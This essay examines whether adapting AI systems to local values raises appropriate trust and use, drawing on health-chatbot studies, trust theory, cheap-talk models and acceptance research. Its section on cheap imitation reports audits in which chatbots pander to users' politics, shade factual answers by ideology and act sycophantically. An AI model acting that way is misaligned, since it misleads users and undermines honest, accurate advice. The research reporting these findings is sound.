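# Does matching AI to local values raise appropriate trust and use?

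## What shared values, appropriate trust and uptake mean

Value localisation means changing an AI system's behaviour to reflect the values or norms of a particular country or community. Developers and governments pursue it partly because they expect people to trust and use a system more if it shares their values. However, researchers measure trust, values and use in different ways, and a system can do well on one measure and badly on another.

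A chatbot for health workers in rural India illustrates the difficulty. For *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025) wrote several versions of a WhatsApp chatbot for Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), women who advise families in their own villages on pregnancy, birth and vaccination. One sample question asked when a baby should have the BCG vaccine, which protects against tuberculosis. The neutral version showed a plain robot and replied that the baby should have it at birth or, failing that, within the first year. The local-peer version showed a health worker, and the same advice came from "Radhika, an ASHA in your area".

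Whether the rewrite succeeds depends on which outcome a developer measures. A health worker might say that she trusts Radhika's version more, act on more of its answers, or get better or worse at spotting the wrong ones. Six months later, she might still be using it, or she might have gone back to ringing her supervisor. The workers in the study, for example, preferred the peer version and often followed it even when it was wrong.

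### Four kinds of adaptation

It is also doubtful whether the Radhika rewrite changed the chatbot's values. Localisation usually combines four kinds of change. Developers can change the language a system works in, including dialect and accent. They can add local facts, such as which vaccines the state clinic stocks or what the law requires. They can change the manner of address, from formal to familiar, or from an institution's voice to a friend's. The fourth kind is a change in values proper, the priorities that determine what the system recommends when two things people care about conflict.

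One of the harder scenarios in the same study illustrates the difference. A mother wants to give birth in a health facility, but her family resists. A chatbot can advise the health worker to keep counselling the family. It can give the same advice in Hindi or English, with or without directions to the nearest clinic, and in the voice of a colleague or the health department. A change in values would change the advice itself. For example, the chatbot might give the family's agreement more weight against the mother's wish and advise the worker to stop counselling them.

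Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP*, similarly distinguish four elements for language technology in general: linguistic form and style, common ground (the knowledge that members of a culture can assume in one another), "aboutness" (the topics people care to talk about), and objectives or values. They also warn that these are hard to separate. In Polish, an offer of help can take the form of a command, which English speakers would find rude. That difference seems to be only one of style. But levels of formality in Japanese reflect the hierarchy of Japanese society, so a developer who changes how politely a Japanese system addresses an older man may also be changing what it conveys about rank.

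Companies tend to group values with other local features. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) lists local languages, accents, laws, cultural norms and values together as what makes AI locally relevant. In its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI lets localisation affect language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. That rule is less clear about how far a system's priorities may shift.

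When developers adapt both a chatbot's values and its manner to local users, it is hard to tell which change affected trust. *AI-Powered Mental Health Chatbots in Africa* (2026), a systematic review, cites a chatbot for elderly people in Thailand that combined Buddhist principles with traditional idioms, and credits the combination with improving trust. The idioms are part of the chatbot's manner and the Buddhist principles may well be part of its values, so a developer who wanted the same effect elsewhere would not know which to copy.

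Much of the technical literature doesn't clearly separate values from preferences. Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, found that 79% of the papers they reviewed on aligning AI with values neither defined nor described what values are, and that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, distinguish values from both goals and preferences. They define values as guiding principles that hold across situations and differ in importance, goals as the concrete ends a person pursues in a given task in the service of those values, and preferences as rankings among the options. For example, a health worker can prefer Radhika's friendly tone to the robot's even if the chatbot shares none of her priorities.

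Value similarity is how closely the priorities an AI system displays match its user's. Perceived value alignment is the user's judgement that the system shares and acts on what matters to them. Hegemann and colleagues built a questionnaire to measure it. The user's judgement can be mistaken. For example, a peer persona might well raise perceived value alignment without changing value similarity.

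### How developers change a system's values

The easiest method is cultural prompting, which means instructing a general model to answer as a person from a named country or culture would. Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025), in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and compared its answers with survey responses from four countries. How closely the answers matched depended on how they asked the question. On a scale where higher means closer, the model scored 0.60 for China when it had to pick an option at once and 0.68 when it could reason first.

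In further training, developers show local people pairs of answers, record which one they prefer, and adjust the model itself towards the preferred kind. The method's only evidence of people's values is their preferences, so the gap that Smart and colleagues describe applies to it directly.

A government or company can also build a separate national model from data it gathers locally, although OpenAI notes that few countries can develop a frontier model (one of the most capable). A locally built model does not necessarily have different values. Hershcovich and colleagues cite a model for Algerian Arabic that beat general Arabic and multilingual models at classifying the sentiment of a text. This shows that the model handles the language better, but not whose priorities it would follow if an Algerian asked it for advice.

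### Trust and its three grounds

Research on trust in machines borrows heavily from management studies. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defined trust as the willingness of one party "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The truster expects the other party to do something important, and accepts the risk whether or not they can monitor or control it. By this definition, a health worker trusts the chatbot when she is willing to send a family home based on its BCG answer, with no supervisor in reach. Reading the answer out of curiosity doesn't require trust, because she risks nothing.

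Some people trust more readily than others. Beyond that general disposition, Mayer and colleagues traced trust to three beliefs about the other party:

- Ability is skill in a particular domain. A manager may trust a colleague's technical analysis and still keep that colleague away from an important customer.
- Benevolence is a wish to do the truster good, apart from any selfish profit motive.
- Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Consistency alone does not suffice: a firm that sticks faithfully to profit at any price lacks integrity in the eyes of anyone who rejects that principle.

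Shared values relate most directly to integrity, since people tend to find principles acceptable when they hold the same ones. They could also relate to benevolence, because a party with the same priorities seems more likely to be on one's side. Mayer and colleagues treat agreement in values as part of integrity, but *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust in people and in machines, groups it with benevolence. *Modelling Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, 2021) provides some evidence for the link with benevolence. It describes a user study in which value similarity between people and artificial agents correlated moderately with how benevolent the agents seemed (r = 0.47).

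Shared values do not necessarily make an adviser more able. A nurse who shares a mother's religion does not know the vaccination schedule any better because of it. Knowledge of local norms is part of the skill in some tasks, surely including counselling a reluctant family. But a user who takes shared values as a sign of competence on a question of fact is making a mistake, and matching the system more closely to its users may make that mistake more tempting.

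Mayer and colleagues also hypothesized that among people at work, integrity matters most early in a relationship, before the truster has had much chance to observe the other person's goodwill. If this carries over to AI, shared values would matter more for getting people to try a system than for keeping them using it.

A scheme for human relationships fits a chatbot somewhat awkwardly. Lee and See's version replaces ability with performance (what the system does and how reliably), integrity with process (whether its way of working suits the situation) and benevolence with purpose (why its designers built it). On this reading, a user's belief that a chatbot means well is largely a belief about the people behind it.

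### Saying, following and returning

Stated trust is the trust people report on a questionnaire. Reliance is acting on a system's advice, which researchers measure by observing what people do. Uptake is starting and continuing to use a system.

Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and other things affect whether one leads to the other. An operator may trust a machine and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on. Research on driving automation still uses this distinction. In *How Can I Trust You?*, reliance means leaving the automation on and paying less attention to driving, which a trusting driver will probably do.

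Experiments show that people's stated trust in an automated system is an imperfect guide to how much they rely on it. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, gave people an automated aid for a colour identification task. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% during the task for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. People's dependence on the aid followed its reliability, but their reported trust did not differ between the groups, so a questionnaire alone would not have detected the change. In a web experiment with dermatologists, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that stated trust did predict how far they moved towards the AI's advice, but it accounted for only 5.8% of the variation.

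People can also rely on something they do not trust. Mayer and colleagues point out that employees cooperate with coworkers they distrust when a powerful manager would punish bad behaviour, or when they have no alternative. A health worker with one chatbot and no doctor within thirty kilometres similarly has little alternative.

Uptake is an even looser term. It can cover someone who opens a chatbot every evening for company but checks each medical answer with a nurse, and someone who follows a single answer about contraception and never comes back. Girl Effect runs health chatbots for young people, including Big Sis in South Africa and Bol Behen in India. Its *Building with GenAI* (2025) reports a South African test that compared users who received answers from generative AI with a control group. The users with generative AI asked 203% more questions, were about 12% more likely to return,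 and were about 13% more likely to say that they intended to visit a health service. These results are encouraging for an organisation that wants to reach girls who have nobody to ask, but they do not show whether the girls could tell a good answer from a bad one. The test also varied the technology rather than the chatbot's sisterly persona, so it does not show whether the persona affected use.

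### When trust is appropriate

Trusting or relying on a system more helps people only as far as the system is trustworthy. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, trace this concern to the 1980s, when users of early computer aids followed advice that was clearly incorrect or irrelevant. According to the review, researchers still have no single definition of appropriate trust and often confuse it with appropriate reliance.

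Appropriate trust is usually defined, following Lee and See, as trust that matches what a system can do, so it rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the task at hand. People misuse a system when they trust it beyond its capabilities. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Too little trust leads people to leave a useful system idle, as some paper-mill operators did when they rejected automated controllers. For a system that gives advice, the corresponding errors are overreliance, which is following wrong advice, and underreliance, which is rejecting correct advice.

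Lee and See also point out that trust can match a system's reliability overall but not distinguish what it does well from what it does badly, which matters a good deal for measurement. They use "resolution" for how finely a person's trust separates better performance from worse, and "specificity" for whether it attaches to particular functions or moments. A health worker may be wise to trust a chatbot on vaccination dates but doubt it on drug doses.

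### The calibration score

Wadhwa and colleagues express this discernment as a number. They showed each health worker a mixture of right and wrong advice and asked, each time, whether she would follow it. The calibration score is then a subtraction:

calibration score = share of correct advice followed − share of wrong advice followed

A score of 1 means that the person follows all the correct advice and none of the wrong advice. A score of 0 means that correctness makes no difference to what the person follows, and a negative score means that the person follows wrong advice more readily than right. (Wadhwa and colleagues call the result "calibrated trust". They reserve "appropriate trust" for the share of correct advice followed, a narrower sense than the usual one.)

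Suppose two people each receive 100 correct answers and 100 wrong ones.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows, of 100 correct answers | 90 | 80 |
| Follows, of 100 wrong answers | 60 | 20 |
| Follows, of all 200 answers | 150 | 100 |
| Calibration score | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 |

User A relies on the system far more, so a developer who counted only how often people take the advice would consider A the success. User B rejects ten more correct answers than A but also rejects forty wrong ones that A accepts, so B scores twice as high.

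By the same arithmetic, a local persona could raise trust without improving anyone's judgement. If the persona raises the share of correct advice that people follow from 70% to 85%, and the share of wrong advice they follow from 40% to 55%, reliance rises by 15 points but the score stays at 0.30.

Despite its name, the score measures something closer to Lee and See's resolution than to their calibration. Someone who randomly follows 70% of the answers from a chatbot that is right 70% of the time has matched reliance to reliability on average, but still scores zero. The score also doesn't account for how often the chatbot is wrong. If it is right 95% of the time, user A makes the right choice in 87.5% of cases and user B in only 80%, because most of the advice B rejects is right. The two users do equally well when the chatbot is right 80% of the time. Above that, B's caution is better only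 if following a wrong answer is sufficiently more harmful than rejecting a right one. At 95% accuracy, it has to be nearly five times as harmful, which may well be the case in maternal health but is not for restaurant tips.

Finally, someone has to decide which advice is correct, and people with different values may dispute that decision. *Beyond the Rubric* (2025) describes a preliminary test of Myna Bolo, a women's health chatbot from a Mumbai organisation, on sexual and reproductive health questions from HealthBench, a widely used set of graded medical questions. Answers that suited the Indian setting lost marks because the grading rules assumed Western norms. Such disputes rarely arise over vaccination dates, but they do arise over whether to keep counselling a family that resists a hospital birth. Wadhwa and colleagues drew on the official ASHA training guides, so advice to stop counselling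 counted as wrong, and a health worker who followed it counted as overreliant. A developer who had localised the chatbot to give families the final say would have marked her as following correct advice.

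## The case for adapting AI to local values

Most people who ask an AI system for advice can't judge its ability. A health worker usually asks a chatbot about a drug dose because she doesn't know the dose, so she can't check the answer against her own knowledge, and she can't inspect the model. But she can form an opinion about the values its answers seem to reflect. People who expect matching AI to local values to raise trust think users like her rely on that opinion instead of judging the chatbot's competence.

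### Salient value similarity

The psychologists Timothy Earle and George Cvetkovich developed this idea in the 1990s as salient value similarity theory. Cvetkovich and Michael Siegrist later tested it in surveys about risky technologies. The theory concerns social trust, which *Salient value similarity, social trust, and risk/benefit perception* (Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth, 2000) defines as the "willingness to rely on those who have the responsibility for making decisions" about technology, medicine and other matters of public health and safety.

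Few members of the public can tell how competently a company runs a nuclear plant. According to the theory, they judge whether the people in charge want what they themselves would want in that situation. "Salient" values are the ones that the situation brings into play. A farmer and a regulator may disagree about religion and taxes, but the farmer may still trust the regulator on pesticides if both put clean groundwater ahead of a bigger harvest. If the theory carries over to AI, developers have to match the values that matter for the task. A model could match a country's average answers on a general values survey and still not match those values.

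Siegrist and colleagues surveyed students at the University of Zürich about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. They proposed that shared values lead to trust, and that trust makes a technology seem more beneficial and less risky. This model explained the students' views of all three technologies very well. The survey also helps explain why people who think a technology is risky also tend to think it is useless, even though it could be both risky and useful. When the researchers controlled for trust, the link between perceived risk and perceived benefit weakened, which suggests that both judgements depend partly on how much people trust whoever is in charge.

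A survey of this kind can't show which belief came first. A student who already liked nuclear power might trust the industry for that reason, and then assume it shares their values.

For *Perception of hazards* (2000), Siegrist and Cvetkovich looked at when trust matters most. They asked 91 students at Eastern Washington University to rate 25 hazardous technologies and activities. For each one, the students judged the risks and benefits, their trust in the authorities that manage it, and their own knowledge of it. Where the students knew little, trust correlated strongly with judged risk and benefit. Where they knew a lot, the researchers found no significant correlation. (With 91 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.2 to count as significant, so they could have missed a weak link.)

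That result matters for AI because many systems exist to help people who know little about the subject. If it carries over, the users least able to check a health chatbot's answers will also rely most on trust when judging it. However, the study measured trust in the authorities rather than value similarity, so it shows how trust may affect people's judgements but not where that trust comes from. Both surveys also covered opinions about human institutions, although researchers have since run experiments on value similarity with AI systems.

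### Why relying on shared values can be rational

An economic model shows that it can be sensible to choose an adviser for its values even when the question is one of fact. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) considered an adviser who knows something the listener doesn't and wants a somewhat different decision than the listener does. Economists call this cheap talk, because sending one message rather than another doesn't in itself leave the adviser better or worse off, and the listener can't verify the message.

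Suppose that a health worker has to decide how hard to press a family to choose a hospital birth. Let d be the danger of a home birth, from 0 for the safest case to 1 for the most dangerous, with every value equally likely. The adviser knows d and the worker does not. After hearing the advice, she chooses how much pressure to apply, p, on the same scale. She wants the pressure to match the danger. The adviser cares more about hospital births than she does and wants the pressure to be higher by an amount b:

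worker's loss = (p − d)²

adviser's loss = (p − d − b)²

Both agree that greater danger calls for greater pressure and disagree only about the level. On this one question, b is the distance between their values.

If the worker believed every figure she heard, the adviser would do best to exaggerate. With b at 0.2 and a danger of 0.5, it would report 0.7. Once she learned to subtract 0.2, it would report 0.9, and exact figures would soon be useless to her. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the model gives a political example, in which an adviser who favours military intervention tells the president that the conflict is very serious instead of admitting to the preference.

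Vaguer advice can survive. Suppose the adviser says only "low" or "high", and the dividing line is at t. When the worker hears "low", her best choice is the middle of the low range, t/2. When she hears "high", it is the middle of the high range, (1 + t)/2. The line is stable only if an adviser who sees a danger of exactly t is indifferent between those two responses. Its preferred pressure, t + b, must therefore fall halfway between them:

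t + b = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2], which gives t = ½ − 2b

With b at 0.2, the line between "low" and "high" falls at 0.1, and the adviser has no reason to lie about which side the danger is on. If the danger is 0.05, for example, the adviser would like a pressure of 0.25. Saying "low" produces a pressure of 0.05, which is 0.20 below that, and saying "high" produces 0.55, which is 0.30 above it. So the adviser says "low", and the worker can believe it. But "high" covers everything from 0.1 to 1, so it tells her very little.

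When b is smaller, the adviser can credibly distinguish more ranges. Each range has to be longer than the one below it by 4b, and together they have to fit on a scale of length 1. The number of ranges, N, can therefore be no more than the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. With that many ranges, the worker's remaining error, meaning the average of her squared misses, is:

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

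The first term is the error that N equal ranges would leave. The second is the extra cost of having unequal ones.

With b = 0.05, three ranges fit, because 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6, but four do not, because 2 × 4 × 3 × 0.05 = 1.2. The remaining error is 1/108 + 0.0025 × 8/3, or about 0.016. With b = 0.2, only two ranges fit and the error is 1/48 + 0.04, or about 0.061. A worker with no advice would do best to choose 0.5 every time, which leaves an error of 1/12, or about 0.083. The table also includes b = 0.1, which *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) uses as an example.

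| Gap in values (b) | Ranges the adviser can credibly distinguish | Worker's remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | every value | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0–0.13, 0.13–0.47, 0.47–1 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0–0.3, 0.3–1 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 0–0.1, 0.1–1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | none | 0.083 |

The adviser knows exactly the same facts in every row. With a gap of 0.05, its advice removes about 81% of the worker's error. With a gap of 0.2 it removes about 27%, and from 0.25 upwards she might as well not ask. A listener who can't check the facts but has some idea of the adviser's values therefore has good reason to prefer one who shares hers. Crawford and Sobel showed that the same relationship holds more generally, under some further assumptions: the listener does better as the two parties' preferences become more similar. (The proof that these range-based equilibria exist contained some incorrect statements, which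 Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected. The theorem stands.)

These figures describe the best case. Whatever the size of the gap, there is also a stable outcome in which the worker ignores the adviser, so the adviser has no reason to give informative advice.

The argument also assumes that the adviser knows the truth. An adviser who shares the worker's values completely but can tell only whether the danger is above or below 0.5 leaves an error of 0.021. The fully informed adviser with a values gap of 0.05 leaves a smaller error of 0.016. A user is therefore better off accepting a small difference in values if the adviser knows enough more.

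Finally, the similarity has to be real. In the basic model, the listener knows the exact size of the gap, b. Renaming a chatbot Radhika does not reduce b, but if the name leads a health worker to believe that b is small, she will think the advice is more candid than it is.

Language models do not behave quite like the adviser in the theory. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the adviser's role, told them the true state and their own bias, and asked each for a single message. The models mostly reported the true figure plus their bias, rather than a vague range. The study scored the messages from 0, for no information about the state, to 1, for complete information. At a bias of 0.12, the average score was about 0.82, excluding one model that broke the required format too often, compared with 0.18 in theory. Telling the models to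 maximise their own payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference.

If a listener knows the bias of such an adviser, she can subtract it and recover the truth, so the difference in values does her no harm. Otherwise, she will aim too high by b nearly every time. If the most pressure she can apply is 1, her error is about 0.002 when b is 0.05, 0.035 when b is 0.2, and 0.117 when b is 0.4. In the last case, she would have done better with no advice. So value similarity still matters with a candid model, but mainly for users who can't tell which way it is biased. That probably describes most users, since a real chatbot's values come from its training and nobody states them as a number.

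The models' candour may also depend on the setting. When the researchers told the models how many ranges the theory allowed, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct range in 84% to 99% of its messages, so it could be strategically vague when prompted. Vagueness would not have helped the models in this game, so the experiment does not show what they would do when vagueness does help.

### Working with a model from one's own culture

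*AI models as cultural beings* (2026), by Tan, Han and colleagues, examined whether people produce better work with a culturally matched system. It compared the American ChatGPT with ErnieBot, from the Chinese company Baidu.

They first tested whether the models differed culturally by putting multiple-choice questions to versions 3.5 and 4 of each, without worked examples, and comparing the answers with established psychological scales for measuring culture. The Chinese and American models largely reflected the norms, values and habits of thought of the cultures their training data came from. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds* describes a study in which the answers of both GPT and ERNIE also shifted with the language of the prompt. In English, both models put more emphasis on the independent individual and on analytic thinking. A foreign model may therefore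 partly match a user's culture when the user writes in their own language.

Tan and colleagues then ran an experiment in which people used AI to solve creative problems. When the model came from the user's own culture, people's solutions to local tasks were more useful, but no more novel. Matching made no such difference on global tasks. The researchers attribute the gain to psychological flow, the state of being absorbed in a task. They found the same results in a field study that paired reports from supervisors and their subordinates, which suggests that the benefit isn't limited to artificial tasks.

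This is good evidence that cultural matching can help people do practical work, but weaker evidence that shared values are the reason. A model's country of origin affects its language, local knowledge and manner as well as its priorities. If shared values made people work better with a model in general, we would expect some gain on global tasks too. Better knowledge of local conditions would explain a gain on local tasks alone. Shared values and local knowledge may both contribute, since a user who doesn't have to keep correcting a model's assumptions might find it easier to stay absorbed in the work.

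Culture may also affect the ratings themselves. In *The Effects of (Dis)similarities Between the Creator and the Assessor*, Chinese and Western assessors each judged stories from their own culture to be more appropriate, although both groups found the Chinese writers' stories more original. If judgements of usefulness work the same way, some of the gain that Tan and colleagues found may reflect what local judges recognise as a good solution. That is hardly a flaw for a local task, because local people have to use the solution.

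Tan and colleagues conclude that cultural alignment between users and AI matters, particularly in creative collaboration. Better ideas are a benefit, but a different outcome from appropriate trust.

### Fairness and self-government

Many supporters of value localisation base their case on the values that general models already have, rather than on trust. These values resemble some people's much more than others'. Tao, Viberg and Baker, in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), compared models' answers with survey data from many countries. Every model they tested expressed values similar to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Researchers at the University of Southern California's Dornsife College also report that AI systems tend to favour individual freedom and fairness and to put less weight on tradition, authority and community. Even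 when users write in languages other than English, the systems often give American or European examples, such as US holidays.

The argument from fairness is that AI that isn't adapted to local values serves some users worse. Cohere's *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026) draws on a survey of users around the world, many of whom said they had to switch from their main language to English to use AI and got inadequate answers because the system did not understand their culture. Cohere sells language models, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the complaint is common. In Communications of the ACM's *Aligning AI with Culture*, Vukosi Marivate, who chairs data science at the University of Pretoria, says widely used models are less relevant to people in many parts of the world and often give them useless or wrong results. Fabro Steibel, who directs the Institute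 for Technology & Society in Rio de Janeiro, gives the example of Senegal, where a user is likely to see answers that reflect the French language and colonial history.

Steibel and Marivate both want models that fit particular cultures, and their reasons would hold even if such models didn't increase trust. Similarly, a court must provide an interpreter for a defendant who doesn't speak its language because the defendant has a right to follow the trial, even if having an interpreter doesn't make defendants trust the court more.

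The argument from self-government concerns who chooses a system's priorities. A company that releases one system worldwide sets b, the gap between the system's preferences and the user's in Crawford and Sobel's model, for everyone, and most of the people affected have no say in it. Developers' priorities can differ politically. PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* describes research in which one group of models tended to favour figures associated with state stability and pro-China views, and to be more critical of people China regards as dissidents. Models from Arabic-speaking countries often favoured figures associated with free markets, and differed from Western models on social issues. If a country's schools and clinics depend on a foreign model, they may adopt priorities that its citizens did not choose and can't change by voting.

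Some governments act on this view. India's federal government launched BharatGen, a programme to build open-source models, in September 2024. According to Communications of the ACM, the project emphasises cultural relevance, including for marginalised communities, and data sovereignty, roughly a country's control over its own data. In February 2025 it released Param 1, a model with 2.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). About 25% of Param 1's training data is in Indian languages, compared with roughly 0.01% for large mainstream models.

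Others want communities rather than governments in charge. The Masakhane Research Foundation, which Marivate co-founded, has more than 1,000 participants from 30 African countries, and local communities manage its research. Steibel adds the economic argument that a country with its own models can produce technology as well as consume it.

The self-government argument is most convincing where the people who will live with an AI system have a real say in it. A national model may give that say to the government alone. A dissident whose government builds a model hostile to dissidents gains no control over AI, even though the model is local. Communications of the ACM acknowledges that communities can disagree over who should govern a model and what information it should contain. The problem is particularly hard in a country like India, which has more than 1,600 languages and dialects and no single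 set of local values to match.

Local ownership also does not guarantee local values. Masakhane can build on open models such as Llama, from an American company, and DeepSeek, from a Chinese one. An adapted version may well keep some of the original model's values.

Fairness also requires that the advice be good. Someone who asks a medical question in Marathi deserves an answer in Marathi that takes account of how she lives, but she deserves a correct answer at least as much. If the local model is less accurate than the foreign one, giving her only the local model would still be unfair.

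## The case against relying on shared values to win trust

Sceptics can accept the arguments from fairness and self-government and still doubt that matching a system's values to its users' is a sound way to win their trust. Some think shared values are too easy to fake. Others think people take up AI because it is useful, works in their language and is backed by institutions they know. A third group thinks many people would prefer an adviser that doesn't take sides.

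### Cheap imitation

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the listener knows how far the adviser's preferences are from her own. A chatbot's user has to guess that distance from its answers, and a developer can make those answers reflect almost any values at very little cost.

The simplest tool is the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes it as a practical way to push a model towards an ideology with little effort, for example by biasing its answers on abortion towards conservative Christian values. Researchers have not settled whether a model can hold such a stance consistently, but an imperfect imitation can still convince someone who asks only a few questions.

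A chatbot's answers can also change within days. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that xAI repeatedly rewrote its chatbot Grok's instructions in July 2025. On July 8, Grok said there were "potentially infinite" genders. By July 11, it dismissed that idea and said there were two. A version for businesses ran without these instructions and gave much more neutral answers to the same political questions.

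Faking shared values is harder for a person than for a chatbot. A regulator who only pretended to care about a farmer's groundwater would have to keep up the pretence for years, in front of colleagues and journalists, and make decisions that fitted it. Shared values may therefore be reasonable evidence that a regulator can be trusted, but poor evidence that a chatbot can.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, can be used to work out how much a match should change a user's mind. Suppose a health worker doesn't know whether a new chatbot is well-meaning (its developer wants to help her patients) or ill-meaning (its developer wants to sell them infant formula). She thinks the two equally likely, so her odds are 1 to 1. Then the chatbot's answers turn out to reflect her values.

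odds after a match = odds before × (share of well-meaning systems that show a match ÷ share of ill-meaning systems that show one)

If a user thinks an AI system is equally likely to be well-meaning or ill-meaning, seeing that it matches her values may change her estimate. If 80% of well-meaning systems and 40% of ill-meaning ones show a match, the probability that the system is well-meaning rises from 50% to about 67%. If both kinds imitate her values 95% of the time, the probability stays at 50%.

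| Well-meaning systems that show a match | Ill-meaning systems that show a match | Her odds after a match | Her odds after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 2 to 1 | 1 to 3 |
| 95% | 80% | 1.2 to 1 | 1 to 4 |
| 95% | 95% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Further matches may not help her much, because a single instruction can produce every match in a conversation. In the first row, a second match would raise the odds to 4 to 1 only if it were independent of the first.

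A user would learn more about a system's intentions from an answer that goes against an ill-meaning developer's interests than from one that expresses her own values. If 90% of well-meaning systems recommend breastfeeding over formula, and only 30% of ill-meaning ones do, that recommendation raises her odds that the system is well-meaning from even to 3 to 1.

In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested whether ChatGPT and Grok present themselves differently to people with different politics. They had another language model play five characters, from a populist right-wing activist to an anti-establishment progressive, each in three tones. The characters argued with the chatbots about immigration, elections and vaccines without stating their ideology. The researchers ran each combination of character and tone 100 times.

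*AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots converged towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources and restaurants to different characters. The most left-wing character received 39% of ChatGPT's health-food recommendations, compared with 20% under an even split.

The effect on factual answers was less consistent. When the researchers asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 US presidential election, ChatGPT gave the most conservative character an explicit no in roughly 60% to 70% of its answers, compared with over 85% for centrists and liberals. Its answers on the main cause of global warming and on whether vaccines do more harm than good barely changed.

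Bisbee and colleagues call their estimates a ceiling, because their characters expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most real users would. The characters were also trying to win the argument, so some of the convergence may be polite concession to anyone who persists.

The ChatGPT model in that audit was GPT-4o, which was already old. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested newer systems from six developers in 7,500 conversations with scripted users who differed only in the views they revealed. On abortion, GPT-5.5 nearly always took a position, which varied with the user's views. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), its answers averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones. The other five systems declined to take a side at least three-quarters of the time.

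Most of the systems stayed close to the scientific consensus on climate change whoever was asking, but Grok 4.3's agreement with the consensus fell from 9.6 out of 10 when it had no information about the user to 6.8 when the user was strongly sceptical. All six systems moved towards the user's view on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, which suggests that they can adapt and that their developers chose to limit this on politics.

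Developers can also reverse that choice. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that the newer version no longer accommodated liberal users on abortion but still accommodated conservatives. A liberal who trusted Grok because it seemed to share her views would have lost that reason to trust it after the update.

If a liberal and a conservative both conclude that the same chatbot shares their politics, at least one of them is wrong. This can happen without anyone meaning harm. People who rate answers during training tend to prefer agreeable ones, so models learn sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Experiments on sycophancy test its effect on users' judgement more directly.

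Supporters of localisation can accept the arithmetic, which shows that a user shouldn't infer good intentions from a match, and still argue that a system that really shares her priorities will tend to give her better advice. They can also distinguish localisation from pandering. A developer who adapts a system to a country can publish the values it aims for and give everyone there the same answers, which makes the system much easier for outsiders to check than one that mirrors each user in private.

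Some commitments are also harder to fake than a conversation. A developer who lets a local organisation inspect the training data and veto changes accepts a constraint that a seller of formula would probably avoid. But most users see only the conversation, not these commitments.

Finally, people rarely start with even odds that a chatbot is well-meaning. If the state health department gives the worker a chatbot, she might put those odds at 9 to 1. If the chatbot shares her values but this is no evidence that it is well-meaning, the odds stay at 9 to 1, and she is still probably right to trust it. But her trust then comes from the health department rather than from the chatbot's values.

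### Usefulness, language and institutions

Other sceptics think this is how people usually come to use AI. They draw on the technology acceptance model, which the researcher Fred Davis developed in the 1980s to explain why people adopt some computer systems and ignore others. *Human Technology Interaction in Generative AI* calls it one of the most influential frameworks of its kind. The model starts with two beliefs, perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use. The first is how much a person thinks the system would help her do her work, and the second is how little effort she thinks it would take. Ease also adds to usefulness, since a tool that is quicker to operate saves more time. The two beliefs shape her attitude to the system, which shapes her intention to use it and so whether she does.

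*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) summarises a successor to the model, the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology. The theory keeps usefulness and ease under other names and adds two influences from outside the user. Social influence is whether people who matter to the user think she should use the system. Facilitating conditions are the practical support she has, such as a working phone, training and a supervisor who allows her to use it.

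Neither model includes shared values as a separate cause. Suppose a developer translates the Radhika chatbot into Marathi, adds directions to local clinics, changes its priorities to suit local families and gets the health department to endorse it. If more health workers then use it, the acceptance models explain the increase without the new priorities, though a supporter of localisation might credit them. The translation reduces effort, the directions make the chatbot more useful, and the endorsement supplies social influence and practical support.

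*Predictors of Health Care Practitioners' Intention to Use AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2024), a meta-analysis by Kleine and others, supports the general approach. Practitioners' intention to use clinical AI had a correlation of 0.66 with each of expected usefulness, social influence and facilitating conditions, and 0.55 with ease of use. But trust had the highest correlation, at 0.73. All these figures concern intended use, which is weaker evidence than actual use.

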